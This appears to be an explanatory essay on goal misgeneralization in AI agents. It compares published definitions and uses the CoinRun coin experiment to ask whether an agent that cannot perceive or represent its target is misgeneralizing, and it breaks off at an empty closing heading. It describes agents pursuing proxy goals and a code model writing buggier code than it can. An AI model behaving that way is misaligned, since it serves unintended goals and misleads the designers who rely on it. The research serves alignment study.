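# Whether a goal can misgeneralize in an agent unable to represent the intended goal

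## The question, and four ways an agent can lack its target

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system, in conditions unlike those of its training, still acts competently but toward something other than what its designers intended. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts toward those that earn reward. The agent started each level on the left and earned reward only for reaching a coin, which always lay at the far right end, past obstacles and enemies. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

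Langosco and colleagues describe this behaviour in two ways. In their introduction, they write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in its new position, but in their account of the experiment, they say the agent ignores it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses the moved coin to explain goal misgeneralization to general readers, also describes the agent as ignoring the coin. The two descriptions differ because ignoring something ordinarily requires having registered it. The agent may have registered the coin but not wanted it, or it may not have registered the coin at all. In the second case, it is unclear whether its goal is what went wrong, because an agent unable to detect coins would have run past this one whatever its goal was.

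### Two kinds of failure

The intended goal is what the designers trained the agent to achieve, here collecting the coin. The target is the object or state of affairs that the intended goal is about, here the coin. A proxy goal is a different goal that earned high reward in training but later requires different behaviour from the intended one, such as reaching the right-hand end of the level. Goal misgeneralization is competent behaviour in a new situation that serves a proxy goal instead of the intended goal. A capability failure is a failure in a new situation because the agent lacks a needed skill, perception or piece of knowledge.

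*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a clear case of capability failure. An agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape with obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order that it does not know at the start. In training, a partner bot visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flip the agent's view vertically, the agent gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent. Nothing suggests that it has acquired a new goal, because it is not visibly doing any other task well.

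In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure with an agent whose view they corrupt by changing the contrast. Both illustrations are failures of perception, because the change affected how the scene reached the network and left the agents' goals and ability to move intact. An agent that cannot see coins also has a failure of perception, but a much narrower one, since it still sees the ledges, the enemies and the end wall and acts on them skilfully. The case resembles the flipped view in its cause and goal misgeneralization in its behaviour. Published definitions differ on whether an agent must have been capable of achieving the intended goal for its goal to count as misgeneralized. This requirement can be called the capability condition.

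The classification matters in practice. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than a capability failure, because an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable agent mainly causes accidents. A coin-blind agent is capable in the sense this argument requires. However, it may need quite a different repair, because changing its reward will not help if the coin never appears on its screen.

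### What "cannot represent the target" may mean

A representation is an internal state that varies with some feature of the world and is available to guide behaviour. A unit in a neural network represents the coin if its activity rises whenever a coin comes into view and the parts of the network that choose actions can use that activity. A representation of the target is missing if the agent has no internal state that tracks the target, whatever the reason. People who say that an agent "cannot represent" its target may mean any of four conditions, which differ in what would have to change before the agent could pursue the target.

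The target may be absent from the input. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained agents to find a coloured line in a small maze. Each agent receives an image in which every pixel is three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. A pure black line on a pure black background has the same values as its surroundings, 0 in all three colours, so no network, however large or well trained, could pick it out of the image. The line is still in the maze, and the agent may reach it by chance. An agent that saw its target throughout training and loses sight of it later still has a detector for it, whereas an agent that never saw its target had no chance to form one.

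Or the target is in the input, and the architecture cannot compute it. Shah and colleagues describe a toy program that books flights for a user, Alice. The program reduces each itinerary to three features: its total cost, its number of stops, and whether any of its flights is at night. It then picks the itinerary with the highest weighted sum,

θ_cost · φ_cost + θ_stops · φ_stops + θ_night · φ_night,

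where the φs are the features and the θs are weights. Learning consists of finding weights that reproduce Alice's past choices; the features themselves never change. Suppose now that Alice wants as few daytime flights as possible. Take two itineraries with the same price and two stops each. One has two flights by day and one at night, the other one by day and two at night. The program presumably receives the departure times, since it can tell that a flight is at night, but the third feature records only that there is some night flight. Both itineraries come out as the same three numbers and get the same score under every possible choice of weights. Shah and colleagues conclude that the program is not capable of choosing the flight with the fewest daytime flights, as this would take a feature that it does not have.

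Deep networks build their own features, so they have fewer limits of this kind, but they still have some. The maze agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek have no recurrent elements, so they carry no memory from one image to the next. No amount of training would let them represent a goal that depended on something seen earlier and now out of view.

Third, the network could have computed the target, but training never produced a detector for it. In the maze experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. If the designer meant "find the line", the red line was the right choice, but most agents went for the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to the colour channel each agent had learned to use to find its goal. Yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can locate a yellow line by looking for bright pixels in the green channel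 alone. That agent will find a yellow gem the same way, but a pure red line does not show up in the green channel. Nothing in training required such an agent to detect the line's shape. The architecture can probably do so, since one agent preferred both a green line and a red line to the yellow gem, and the researchers suggest that it may have learned the shape. However, their evidence consists of the agents' choices, so a missing shape detector is plausible, but some agents may have had one and not used it.

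Newer work on how training selects among features suggests the same. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape in a maze, in some cases followed by a second object. They then recorded which of two objects each agent reached first in mazes unlike the ones it was trained in. When training used a single goal object, colour and shape predicted reward equally well, but shape generally had more influence on what the agents later pursued. A feature's availability, meaning how easily a network extracts it from its input, is therefore distinct from how well it predicts reward. They also found that when the second object shared a feature with the first, agents came to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Apparently, when a feature already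 earns the reward, there is little pressure to learn another. These findings are also about behaviour, and an agent may still detect a feature that it does not value.

Finally, an agent may have a detector for the target that its policy, the part that selects actions, does not use. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of a dialogue in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 and first asks the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. The model handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but it asked a question even when there were none. When told to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer 8 only after the user replied. The intended goal was to compute the expression with as few questions as possible, so the target is the state in which nothing remains to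 be asked. The model seems to have had the information it needed to recognise that state. Given −1 + g, it asked only for g, so it could tell a number from an unknown, and its prompt described a computer that gives the value once it knows all the variables. Nobody looked inside the network for a representation of the target state, but a failure to use the distinction explains the behaviour better than an inability to make it.

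An agent that has a coin detector but doesn't use it is still able to represent the coin. Suppose an agent were given the intended goal by some direct intervention, with nothing else about it changed. If it cannot observe the target, if its architecture cannot represent the target, or if training never gave it a detector, it will still fail, because no state inside it indicates where the target is. If it has a detector that was merely unused, it can now succeed. It lacked only the connection between the information and its choice of action, and that connection is a large part of what it means for an agent to have a goal.

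An actual agent may fall between these conditions. Langosco and colleagues remark that an agent might not recognize the coin "when it is positioned elsewhere", which suggests a detector that responds to a coin beside the end wall but not to the same coin on a ledge halfway through the level. Such an agent represents its target in the first setting but not in the second, and only the second setting matters for explaining its failure there.

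### Unseen is not unrepresentable

An agent may still represent something missing from its input by inferring it from what it does observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes observable variables, which the agent can access immediately when it makes a given decision, from latent variables, which are all the others. One of its examples is Neptune, which is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found it by telescope about one degree from the calculated position. Until then Neptune had been latent for the astronomers calculating its position, but they had represented it well enough to say where to look.

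For this, they needed a visible effect of Neptune's gravity and a theory that let them work back from the effect to its cause. Friedl and colleagues make the same point with an AI system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The reports don't measure sunshine, but sunshine affects what they do measure, so the system may be able to guess it.

Neptune is also an example of the reverse. Galileo recorded its position in 1612 and 1613 while observing Jupiter, but he apparently took it for a star, and there is no clear evidence that he identified it as a planet. A target's presence in the input is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for representing it.

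An agent whose input omits the target is unable to represent it only if the target also leaves no usable trace in that input. A black line placed at random in a black maze leaves no trace in the image. In CoinRun, however, the coin always lay beside the end wall during training, so even an agent blind to coins could in principle have inferred the coin's location from the wall. Once the coin was moved, that agent would run to the wall because it did not know where the coin was, which is a capability failure. An agent that simply aimed for the wall would take the same path. The path alone is therefore not enough reason to think the CoinRun agent made such an inference, but it does not rule it out.

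### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can find out which condition holds in several ways. The most common is to change the agent's surroundings and watch what it does, for instance by moving the coin, or by making it invisible and checking whether the agent's score drops. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows how such tests can separate a proxy goal from incompetence. It includes a game in which a mouse needs keys to open chests. In levels with at most three reachable chests, a mouse carrying more than three keys was evidently still skilled at collecting something. Such behaviour reveals little about whether the mouse, or the CoinRun agent, registered the thing it passed.

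Attribution maps bear more directly on that. They mark the parts of an image that a network's output is most sensitive to, usually by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used attribution to explore which objects a CoinRun network detects and how they influence its choice of actions.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a feature, such as the presence of a coin, from a network's internal activity. If it succeeds, the information is in the network, but the policy may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can edit the activity while the network runs, for example by suppressing the state that seems to represent the coin, and see whether the agent acts differently.

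The remaining method is to train the agent further. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as capable of a task if, with a changed prompt or a little extra data, it can learn the task quickly compared with learning it from scratch. For the coin, this quick-tuning test measures how much extra training the agent needs before it goes after a coin in the middle of a level. An agent with an unused coin detector should need little, because it only has to connect the detector to its actions, while an agent without one must first learn to detect the coin.

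## What the published definitions say about an agent blind to the coin

Suppose three agents trained on levels where the coin always lies beside the end wall, and now play levels where it lies on a random ledge. All three clear the obstacles, dodge the enemies, run past the coin and stop at the wall.

The erased-coin agent plays new levels in which the game draws background over the coin, so the coin can still be collected but doesn't affect any pixel. Nothing else on the screen reveals its position, and the time limit is too short for any player to search more than a few ledges. The fast-learning agent has the coin on its screen but has no internal state that tracks it, although a little more training would produce one. The unused-detector agent has an internal state that tracks the coin, but its policy doesn't use that state.

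The published definitions of goal misgeneralization all require the agent to act competently in the new situation, but they differ on what it must be competent at.

### Competence at any goal

The least demanding definition is informal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a policy that behaves as desired in training and then fails in a new situation. They call the failure goal misgeneralization if

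1. the policy's behaviour in the new situation competently advances a high-level goal, and
2. that goal is not the intended one.

A failure is goal misgeneralization if the policy acts competently but does something the designers didn't want, and capability misgeneralization if the policy acts incompetently. Neither definition depends on whether the policy could have pursued the intended goal. Getting past enemies and gaps to the end wall takes competence, and it is not what the designers wanted, so all three agents show goal misgeneralization.

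The erased-coin agent may qualify even if it has learned the intended goal and heads for the wall only because coins used to lie there, since its behaviour would still competently advance the goal of reaching the wall. One could reply that reaching the wall is then only a means and that the "high-level goal" is still the coin, but the wording doesn't settle which reading is right.

Ngo and colleagues draw the distinction because improving a policy's capabilities can affect the two failures differently. They imagine a policy that plans with a learned transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a learned reward model, which scores states. A better transition model should reduce capability failures, but it may make matters worse if the reward model is biased, because the policy then plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

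In PlaNet, a planning agent that Ngo and colleagues describe, coin-blindness would be a fault in the part that estimates the current state from the agent's observations, not in the transition model or the reward model. If the estimated state contains nothing about coins, the transition model cannot predict that a jump will lead to one, and the reward model cannot score the jump higher for reaching one. The same fault therefore damages both the agent's predictions and its goal.

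The paper has a separate concept for goals inside the network. A policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to certain favoured outcomes. The definition of goal misgeneralization does not require a policy to plan in this way.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues first describe goal misgeneralization in words, as a case where the agent earns little reward in the new environment because it still acts capably but appears to be optimising some other reward. To make "appears to be optimising" precise, they follow *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which proposes describing a system that turns inputs into outputs either as a device, by stating which output follows which input, or as an agent, by stating what it optimises.

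Which description works better depends on the system. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newtonian physics than from a wish to reach the ground, which would not explain its parabolic path. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple: "start heating when the temperature drops below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting". Orseau and colleagues contrast these with a neural network that plays the board game go. Described as a device, the network is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts much of what it does. This holds even if the network only reacts to the current board and never searches ahead.

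Langosco and colleagues turn each kind of description into a mixture, a weighted average over all descriptions of that kind:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

Here τ is a trajectory, the record of what the system did in one run. In the agent mixture, R ranges over possible reward functions, η_agt(R) is the weight that an observer gives to R in advance, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing R would produce τ. The device mixture has the same form, except that d ranges over policies, rules that lead from observations to actions. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if

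1. its reward in the new environment is low, and
2. p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average for the trajectories it produces there.

A purposeful path favours the agent mixture, as an invented example shows. Suppose that any of 200 squares on a grid is equally likely to be the goal, and that a system takes ten steps, each of them the only best step toward one particular square. In their grid experiment, Langosco and colleagues model an agent as taking a best step with some fixed probability, and average over all values of that probability. On this model, the ten steps have a probability of 1/11 if that square is the goal. The agent mixture therefore gives the path a probability of at least 1/200 × 1/11, or 1 in 2,200. Choosing each step at random from four directions would produce the same path about once in a million tries. A device mixture can do better than chance by picking up regularities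 such as "keep going straight", but a device that reacts only to the cell in front of it has no good way to predict turns that depend on where the goal is.

To test the definition, Langosco and colleagues generated four kinds of path in a 20-by-20 grid. They produced the paths by rule, without training a network.

| Type of path | How the path arises | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that the system is an agent |
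|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Shortest route to a fixed square that holds the reward | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest route to the same square after the reward has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random steps from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | Shortest route to the reward in its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A lower number in either log column means that the mixture makes the path more probable. The last column is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev), which is Bayes' rule with even starting odds. For the misgeneralizing paths, the gap between 14.1 and 30 means that each path is about eight million times more probable under the agent mixture than under the other.

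The capability failure imitates a policy that has memorised a single route. It wanders for 50 steps and follows the memorised route only if it happens to cross that route. Guessing among four directions for 50 steps gives 50 × ln 4 ≈ 69.3, so the device mixture does about as well as guessing and the agent mixture does slightly worse.

Misgeneralizing and robust paths are both classified as produced by agents, so only the low reward in condition 1 separates them. Neither condition depends on whether the system could detect where the reward had moved. A policy whose only input was its own position could have taken every misgeneralizing path.

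The same reasoning applies to the three CoinRun agents. All three get low reward, so they misgeneralize if "reach the end wall" explains their runs better than a fixed rule does. Erasing the coin changes what a device would observe, which could shift p_dev a little, but the coin plays no part in the behaviour that either mixture has to explain. Langosco and colleagues call a policy that treats the coin as invisible "fully misgeneralizing" and use it as a baseline in their CoinRun experiment.

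But they did not compute the mixtures for CoinRun. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define. The result may also depend on which devices an observer allows. Like the thermostat's rule, "Run right, and jump when something is in the way" is about as simple as the goal it would replace. An observer who preferred the rule would say that none of the three agents had a goal, whether or not they could see coins.

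The description in words is stricter than the formal definition in one respect. It says that the agent's reward is low *because* the agent optimises something else, while the formal definition has no such causal clause. The erased-coin agent would miss the coin whatever it optimised, so the erasure alone is enough to explain its low reward. A reader who takes the "because" literally could therefore exclude this agent.

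### Falling short of the best policy

Friedl and colleagues set a higher standard of competence. They model an environment as a graph of variables with separate nodes for the agent's decisions and its utility, the quantity that training rewards. Arrows into a decision mark what the agent observes when it decides, and a policy states what to do given those observations. An agent, in their terms, supplies a policy for every way in which the environment's probabilities might change. It is robustly capable if all of these policies are optimal. Such an agent goal-misgeneralizes if

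1. on the training distributions, its policies are optimal for the training objective U, and
2. on the new distributions, its policies are optimal for some other utility function Ũ but very suboptimal for U.

Trained CoinRun agents sometimes die or get stuck, so the definition fits only an idealised version of them. An agent can meet condition 1 without a coin detector, because as long as the coin lies beside the wall, an agent that heads for the wall collects it every time.

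Erasing the coin affects whether the agent meets condition 2, under which a policy is very suboptimal if its expected utility is far below that of the best policy using the same observations. If the coin changes no pixel and there is no time to search, even the best policy finds it only by luck. The erased-coin agent does little worse than that, so it does not goal-misgeneralize. With unlimited time it might, because a policy that searched every ledge would find the coin, and running to the wall would then be far from optimal. The fast-learning agent and the unused-detector agent have the coin on their screens, so a much better policy is available to them, and both misgeneralize.

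This comparison partly serves as a capability condition, but it concerns what any policy could achieve with the agent's observations, not what this particular agent could learn to do. The verdict on the fast-learning agent would be the same if it learned slowly.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also requires no competence at the intended goal. It uses a related measure of failure, regret, which is the expected return of an optimal policy in a level minus that of the agent's policy. The paper's main analysis assumes that the policy observes the whole level, which rules out an erased coin. For levels the policy observes only in part, the paper's guarantee allows for the least regret any single policy could achieve.

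Friedl and colleagues also make an assumption that affects the fast-learning agent. They study how to train AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, so they model both the agent's beliefs and the environment, and they assume that the two models contain the same variables. An agent may then be wrong about where the coin is, but it cannot lack the variable. This assumption excludes what they call ontology mismatch, and they list it among their limitations. They ask what an honest answer would be when the question is about something that has no counterpart in the agent's model of the world.

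Their definition of goal misgeneralization mentions only the environment and the two utility functions, so by its wording alone it can apply to the fast-learning agent. But if that agent has no concept of a coin, it is not the kind of agent their framework describes.

### The capability condition

Shah and colleagues require competence at the intended goal itself. On their definition, a model goal-misgeneralizes in a new setting if

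1. its capabilities there include those necessary to achieve the intended goal,
2. its behaviour there is not consistent with the intended goal, and
3. its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal.

Condition 1, the capability condition, is presented as an addition to the definition of Langosco and colleagues. Under this condition, if a model cannot pursue the intended goal, its failure would count as a failure of capability generalization.

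A model is "capable" of a task in a given setting if it passes the quick-tuning test, meaning that a little prompting or fine-tuning (further training on a small amount of data) is enough to make it perform the task well there. Its behaviour is "consistent" with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well without any tuning. A goal in this sense is a capability that the model already exhibits, and several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues add that the model need not have an internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it.

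Their flight-booking program can be checked against every condition, because they assume that one can tune it by resetting its three weights. Alice dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, which corresponds to weights of −1, −5 and −3. In both training examples she chose a non-stop flight over flights with a stop. The program happens to learn weights of 1, −5 and 2, which predict those choices equally well. In the test it books the worst flight on the list, because the learned weights favour high prices and night flights. This is goal misgeneralization, since resetting the weights would have produced the right booking. If Alice had wanted the fewest daytime flights, condition 1 would have failed, and a bad booking would have been a capability failure.

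Shah and colleagues can consistently require the skills for a goal without requiring a representation of it. They infer goals from behaviour, so the model needs no internal state that marks some outcome as the one to bring about. Their capability condition concerns what the model could do after some tuning. Fetching a coin from a random ledge takes jumping, dodging and some way of locating the coin, so the necessary skills will usually include detecting the target. Shah and colleagues do not state this as a general rule, but it fits their treatment of the flight program, which lacks the capability because it lacks a feature.

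The condition applies to the new setting. An agent that saw every coin in training can still fail the condition once the game erases the coin, because no amount of tuning would make the agent perform well in levels where nothing it observes reveals the coin. Its failure is therefore a capability failure.

The fast-learning agent passes the quick-tuning test even though it has no representation of the coin, because the test compares the further training an agent would need to pursue the target with the training needed to learn the whole task. This agent already knows how to run, jump and dodge. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents for 200 million time steps. If an agent needed ten million more to start detecting coins and going after them, that would be a twentieth of the original training and would plausibly count as quick. Shah and colleagues set no threshold and call their account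 of capability provisional, but an agent is more likely to pass if its missing detector is a small part of what the task requires.

Their criteria for choosing examples are looser than their definition. The model must behave well in training and badly afterwards, visibly retain clear capabilities, and achieve a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task. The erased-coin agent would meet all of these criteria, because the retained capabilities need not be the ones the intended goal requires.

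### An earlier definition for a model that writes code

Shah and colleagues adapted their notion of capability from a definition that the developers of Codex, an OpenAI language model that writes computer code, had published in 2021. That definition concerns "intent misalignment", roughly a model's failure to try to do what its user wants. A model is intent misaligned if it produces output B in some case where the user would prefer output A, and it is also

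1. capable of producing A instead, and
2. capable of distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

The developers offer these as sufficient conditions, so a model that does not meet one of them may still be misaligned. The definition does not require a new situation or a coherent alternative goal, so it is broader than the definitions of goal misgeneralization.

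The developers accept several kinds of evidence that a model has a capability. Prompting, fine-tuning on much less data than the original training, or editing the network directly may bring the capability out. Success at another task that requires the capability is also accepted, as indirect evidence. For example, if touching a coin ended the level and an agent learned to steer around coins, it could evidently detect them.

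In CoinRun, A would be turning toward the ledge and B would be running on. Running on is the right choice when the coin is beside the wall, so an agent meets condition 2 only if it can tell where the coin is. None of the other definitions states such a requirement separately. The unused-detector agent meets both conditions, and the erased-coin agent meets neither.

The fast-learning agent is harder to classify. The developers want techniques that draw out latent capabilities rather than add new ones, and giving the agent a detector it lacks seems to add one. But they applied a looser standard to Codex. When they judged it misaligned for writing buggier code after buggy examples, they assumed that fine-tuning could easily teach it to detect an instruction to write correct code, and took this to imply that it could tell the two situations apart. By that standard, the fast-learning agent qualifies.

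### Verdicts on the three agents

None of these works discusses the three agents, so every verdict in the table is an inference from the wording of a definition. "Yes" means that the agent exhibits goal misgeneralization or, in the last row, intent misalignment.

| Definition | Coin erased from the pixels | No detector, but learns one quickly | Has a detector and does not use it |
|---|---|---|---|
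| Ngo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Langosco and colleagues, formal version | Yes, if a goal explains the run better than a fixed rule | Yes, on the same proviso | Yes, on the same proviso |
| Friedl and colleagues | No, if no policy could do much better | Yes by the wording, but outside the framework if the agent has no concept of a coin | Yes |
| Shah and colleagues | No, a capability failure | Yes | Yes |
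| Codex developers | Conditions not met | Probably yes | Yes |

None of the five definitions, as worded, requires the agent to represent the coin while running past it. The stricter ones exclude the erased-coin agent for other reasons, either because its observations do not allow it to succeed or because tuning could not make it succeed.

The speed of learning affects the verdict under only some of the definitions. Suppose the agent without a detector needed as much further training to pursue coins as a new agent would need to learn the whole game. It would then fail the quick-tuning test, and its run past the coin would become a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition, even though the run itself would be exactly the same. The conditions in the Codex paper would probably no longer hold either. The other three verdicts would stay the same.

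## Whether the CoinRun agent registers the coin

The erased-coin, fast-learning and unused-detector agents are imaginary, but Langosco and colleagues trained a real agent. The coin was on its screen, so it is not the erased-coin agent. It may have had a coin detector that it didn't use, or it may have had none. If it had none, whether the case counts as goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition would depend on how quickly the agent could learn one. Langosco and colleagues write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin", which describes a failure of perception, but they classify the case as a failure of goals.

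The agent learned to play the version of CoinRun from Procgen, a collection of games in which a program generates each level. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ends the level. The agent trained on 100,000 levels with an actor-critic method, so its network has two outputs. The actor chooses the agent's actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses this estimate to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

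The agent's network receives only the current image and has no memory of earlier ones. A shared convolutional network, often called the trunk, first scans the image with small filters that respond to local patterns. Two separate networks then receive its output, one for the actor and one for the critic.

In the test levels, the coin was at a random spot the agent could reach, and the agent had never trained on such a level.

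### Hiding the coin

An agent that ignores the coin still collects some coins because its route happens to pass through them. Langosco and colleagues' invisible-coin baseline measures how often this happens. Their agents reached the end of the level without the coin less often than this baseline implies, even when the coin was always at the end in training. Seeing the coin may therefore have drawn them slightly toward it. But an agent that dies or gets stuck doesn't reach the end either, so these failures could account for part of the difference.

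Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. They trained ten agents for each condition and tested each on 1,000 episodes. The agents that had only seen coins at the end of the level earned nearly the same reward whether or not the moved coin was visible. Shah and colleagues infer that these agents collected coins only by running into them on the way.

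If two conditions differ only in the coin's pixels, a reliable difference in the results means that those pixels affected the agent's actions, but not that the agent recognised a coin. It might, for instance, treat an object in an unfamiliar place as an obstacle, jump, and sometimes land on it. Equal rewards make it unlikely that the agent was pursuing the coin, but they don't prove that the pixels had no effect, because the agent may have jumped at different moments and collected as many coins by luck.

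Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, instead compared a trained agent with a script that switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. The agent, trained on 100,000 default levels, collected the coin 59.13% of the time on 50,000 test levels with moved coins. The script collected it 55.50% of the time. The agent's figure has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap.

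But Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent did better than the script only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck. A player that survives longer passes more coins. Comparing the same agent with the coin visible and hidden would be a better test of whether the coin matters, because the agent's other skills would stay the same.

In one level they also watched, the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin visible below and behind it. An agent that recognised the coin and wanted it would presumably turn back. This behaviour is equally consistent with an agent that doesn't recognise the coin and one that recognises it but doesn't want it.

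### What the critic responds to

Langosco and colleagues also examined their network's outputs, mainly the critic's. They compared its average estimate across 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than at other stages, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

This includes the end of the level, where the coin had always been in training. If the critic had recognised the coin only there, removing it should have lowered the estimate. The critic therefore seems to have relied on the surroundings all along, rather than on the coin until it was moved. However, an average can hide opposite effects if the coin raises the estimate in some images and lowers it in others.

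Their attribution maps of the critic's estimate highlight the end wall at least as much as the coin. The maps occasionally highlight the coin, along with enemies and buzzsaws, and Langosco and colleagues allow that the coin might be somewhat important to the critic. This is compatible with the comparison of averages, because the maps measure the effect of slight pixel changes, and an estimate can be sensitive to slight changes around the coin even if removing the coin makes no consistent difference.

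None of this shows that the trunk fails to detect the coin. The trunk could contain a unit that responds to coins, and the critic's own layers could give that unit no weight. The actor's own layers could still use it.

A further experiment shows that the actor and the critic learned different things. Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An actor with the same preference would have stopped there or come back. Since the actor does not share the critic's preference for the wall, it may not share the critic's indifference to the coin either.

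The permeable wall provides evidence about whether an agent that cannot see coins was using the wall to infer where the coin was, though it does not test whether the agent sees coins. An agent using the wall this way would have a reason to stop there, and the real agent never stopped. The agent could still be pursuing the coin if it had learned only that coins lie further to the right, but it would then behave the same as an agent whose goal is simply to move right.

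### A coin detector in another network

*Understanding RL Vision* reports a coin detector in a different CoinRun agent. That agent trained for around two billion time steps on the original version of the game, in which the coin also lies at the end of the level. Its network has five convolutional layers and, like that of Langosco and colleagues, no memory.

A convolutional layer produces a list of numbers, one for each of its channels, at each position in the image. The researchers collected a few thousand images from the agent's play and used non-negative matrix factorization to find a few combinations of channels that account for most of the layer's activity. They then looked at the image patches that activated each combination most strongly. In the third layer, one combination responded to coins, while others responded to buzzsaws, enemies or the edges of platforms. Coins generally raised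 the critic's estimate, and enemies lowered it.

A network can therefore develop a coin detector even if every coin in its training lies at the end of the level. The critic in the other experiment did not respond to the coin, and this difference may be partly due to chance, because coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. The researchers point out that the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. It could also add 2% for the wall and nothing for the coin. All three give the same estimates in training, so the rewards do not favour any of them.

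It is less clear whether the detector would work on a moved coin. The images came from levels where the coin lay at the end, so they don't show whether it detects coins anywhere or only near walls. In one episode, the critic's estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step because the network misclassified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin.

The coin's position on the screen may also matter. The same channel combination responds to a white square that the game draws in the top left corner when the agent is running right at full speed, so later layers must process its activity differently depending on where in the image it occurs. The agent is always in the centre of the image. During training, coins never appeared in the left half, because the agent always approached them from the left and the level ended when it touched one. Once an agent has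 run past a moved coin, the coin is in the left half. The channel combination may respond to it there, but nothing in training would have led the later layers to treat that response as a sign of a coin.

This could explain why an agent at the end wall doesn't turn back for a coin behind it, but not why the agent ran past the coin, because a coin on a ledge ahead appears in the right half of the image, as coins did in training.

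#### Removing a detector

To check what their detectors did, the researchers edited the network. If *v* is the channel combination for buzzsaws and *a* is the layer's activity at some position, they arranged for the next layer to receive

a − (v · a / ‖v‖²) v

instead of *a*. This removes the part of the activity that lies along *v* and leaves the rest unchanged. They made one such edit for buzzsaws and another for enemies moving left, and tested each network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by cause.

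| Network and levels | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edit for buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edit for enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The buzzsaw edit made the agent run into many more buzzsaws and hardly affected its other failures, so the policy had been using that detector. But the agent did much worse still when the game made buzzsaws invisible. By this measure, the edit removed only about two-fifths of its ability to see them. Further editing could not remove more than about half without damaging other skills. The researchers conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

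They did not make an edit for coins, but their results suggest caution when searching for a coin detector in the agent that ran past the coin. A network may detect an object in several ways, so failing to find one clear detector would not show that the network cannot detect the object.

#### Diversity and interpretable features

The researchers could find features that made sense to a human only when the agent had trained on many levels. An agent trained on just 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level took, and the features it used for this focused on irrelevant background objects. Two researchers separately judged features in networks trained on different numbers of levels. They rated between 4% and 53% of the features as interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, and between 70% and 96% in networks trained on 100,000 levels, depending on the network and the rater.

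They propose a *diversity hypothesis*, which says that a network usually forms interpretable features for a given kind of thing, such as whole objects, if and only if its training varies that kind of thing enough. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven" and note that their ratings were subjective and that the raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen.

The hypothesis suggests why an agent might detect coins only in their usual place. CoinRun varies the layout of its levels, so an agent has to recognise objects in many arrangements, but the coin's position relative to the end of the level stays the same. Training therefore rewards an agent for telling enemies from platforms wherever they appear, but being able to detect coins away from the wall would not increase its reward.

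### Agents that learn to fetch moved coins

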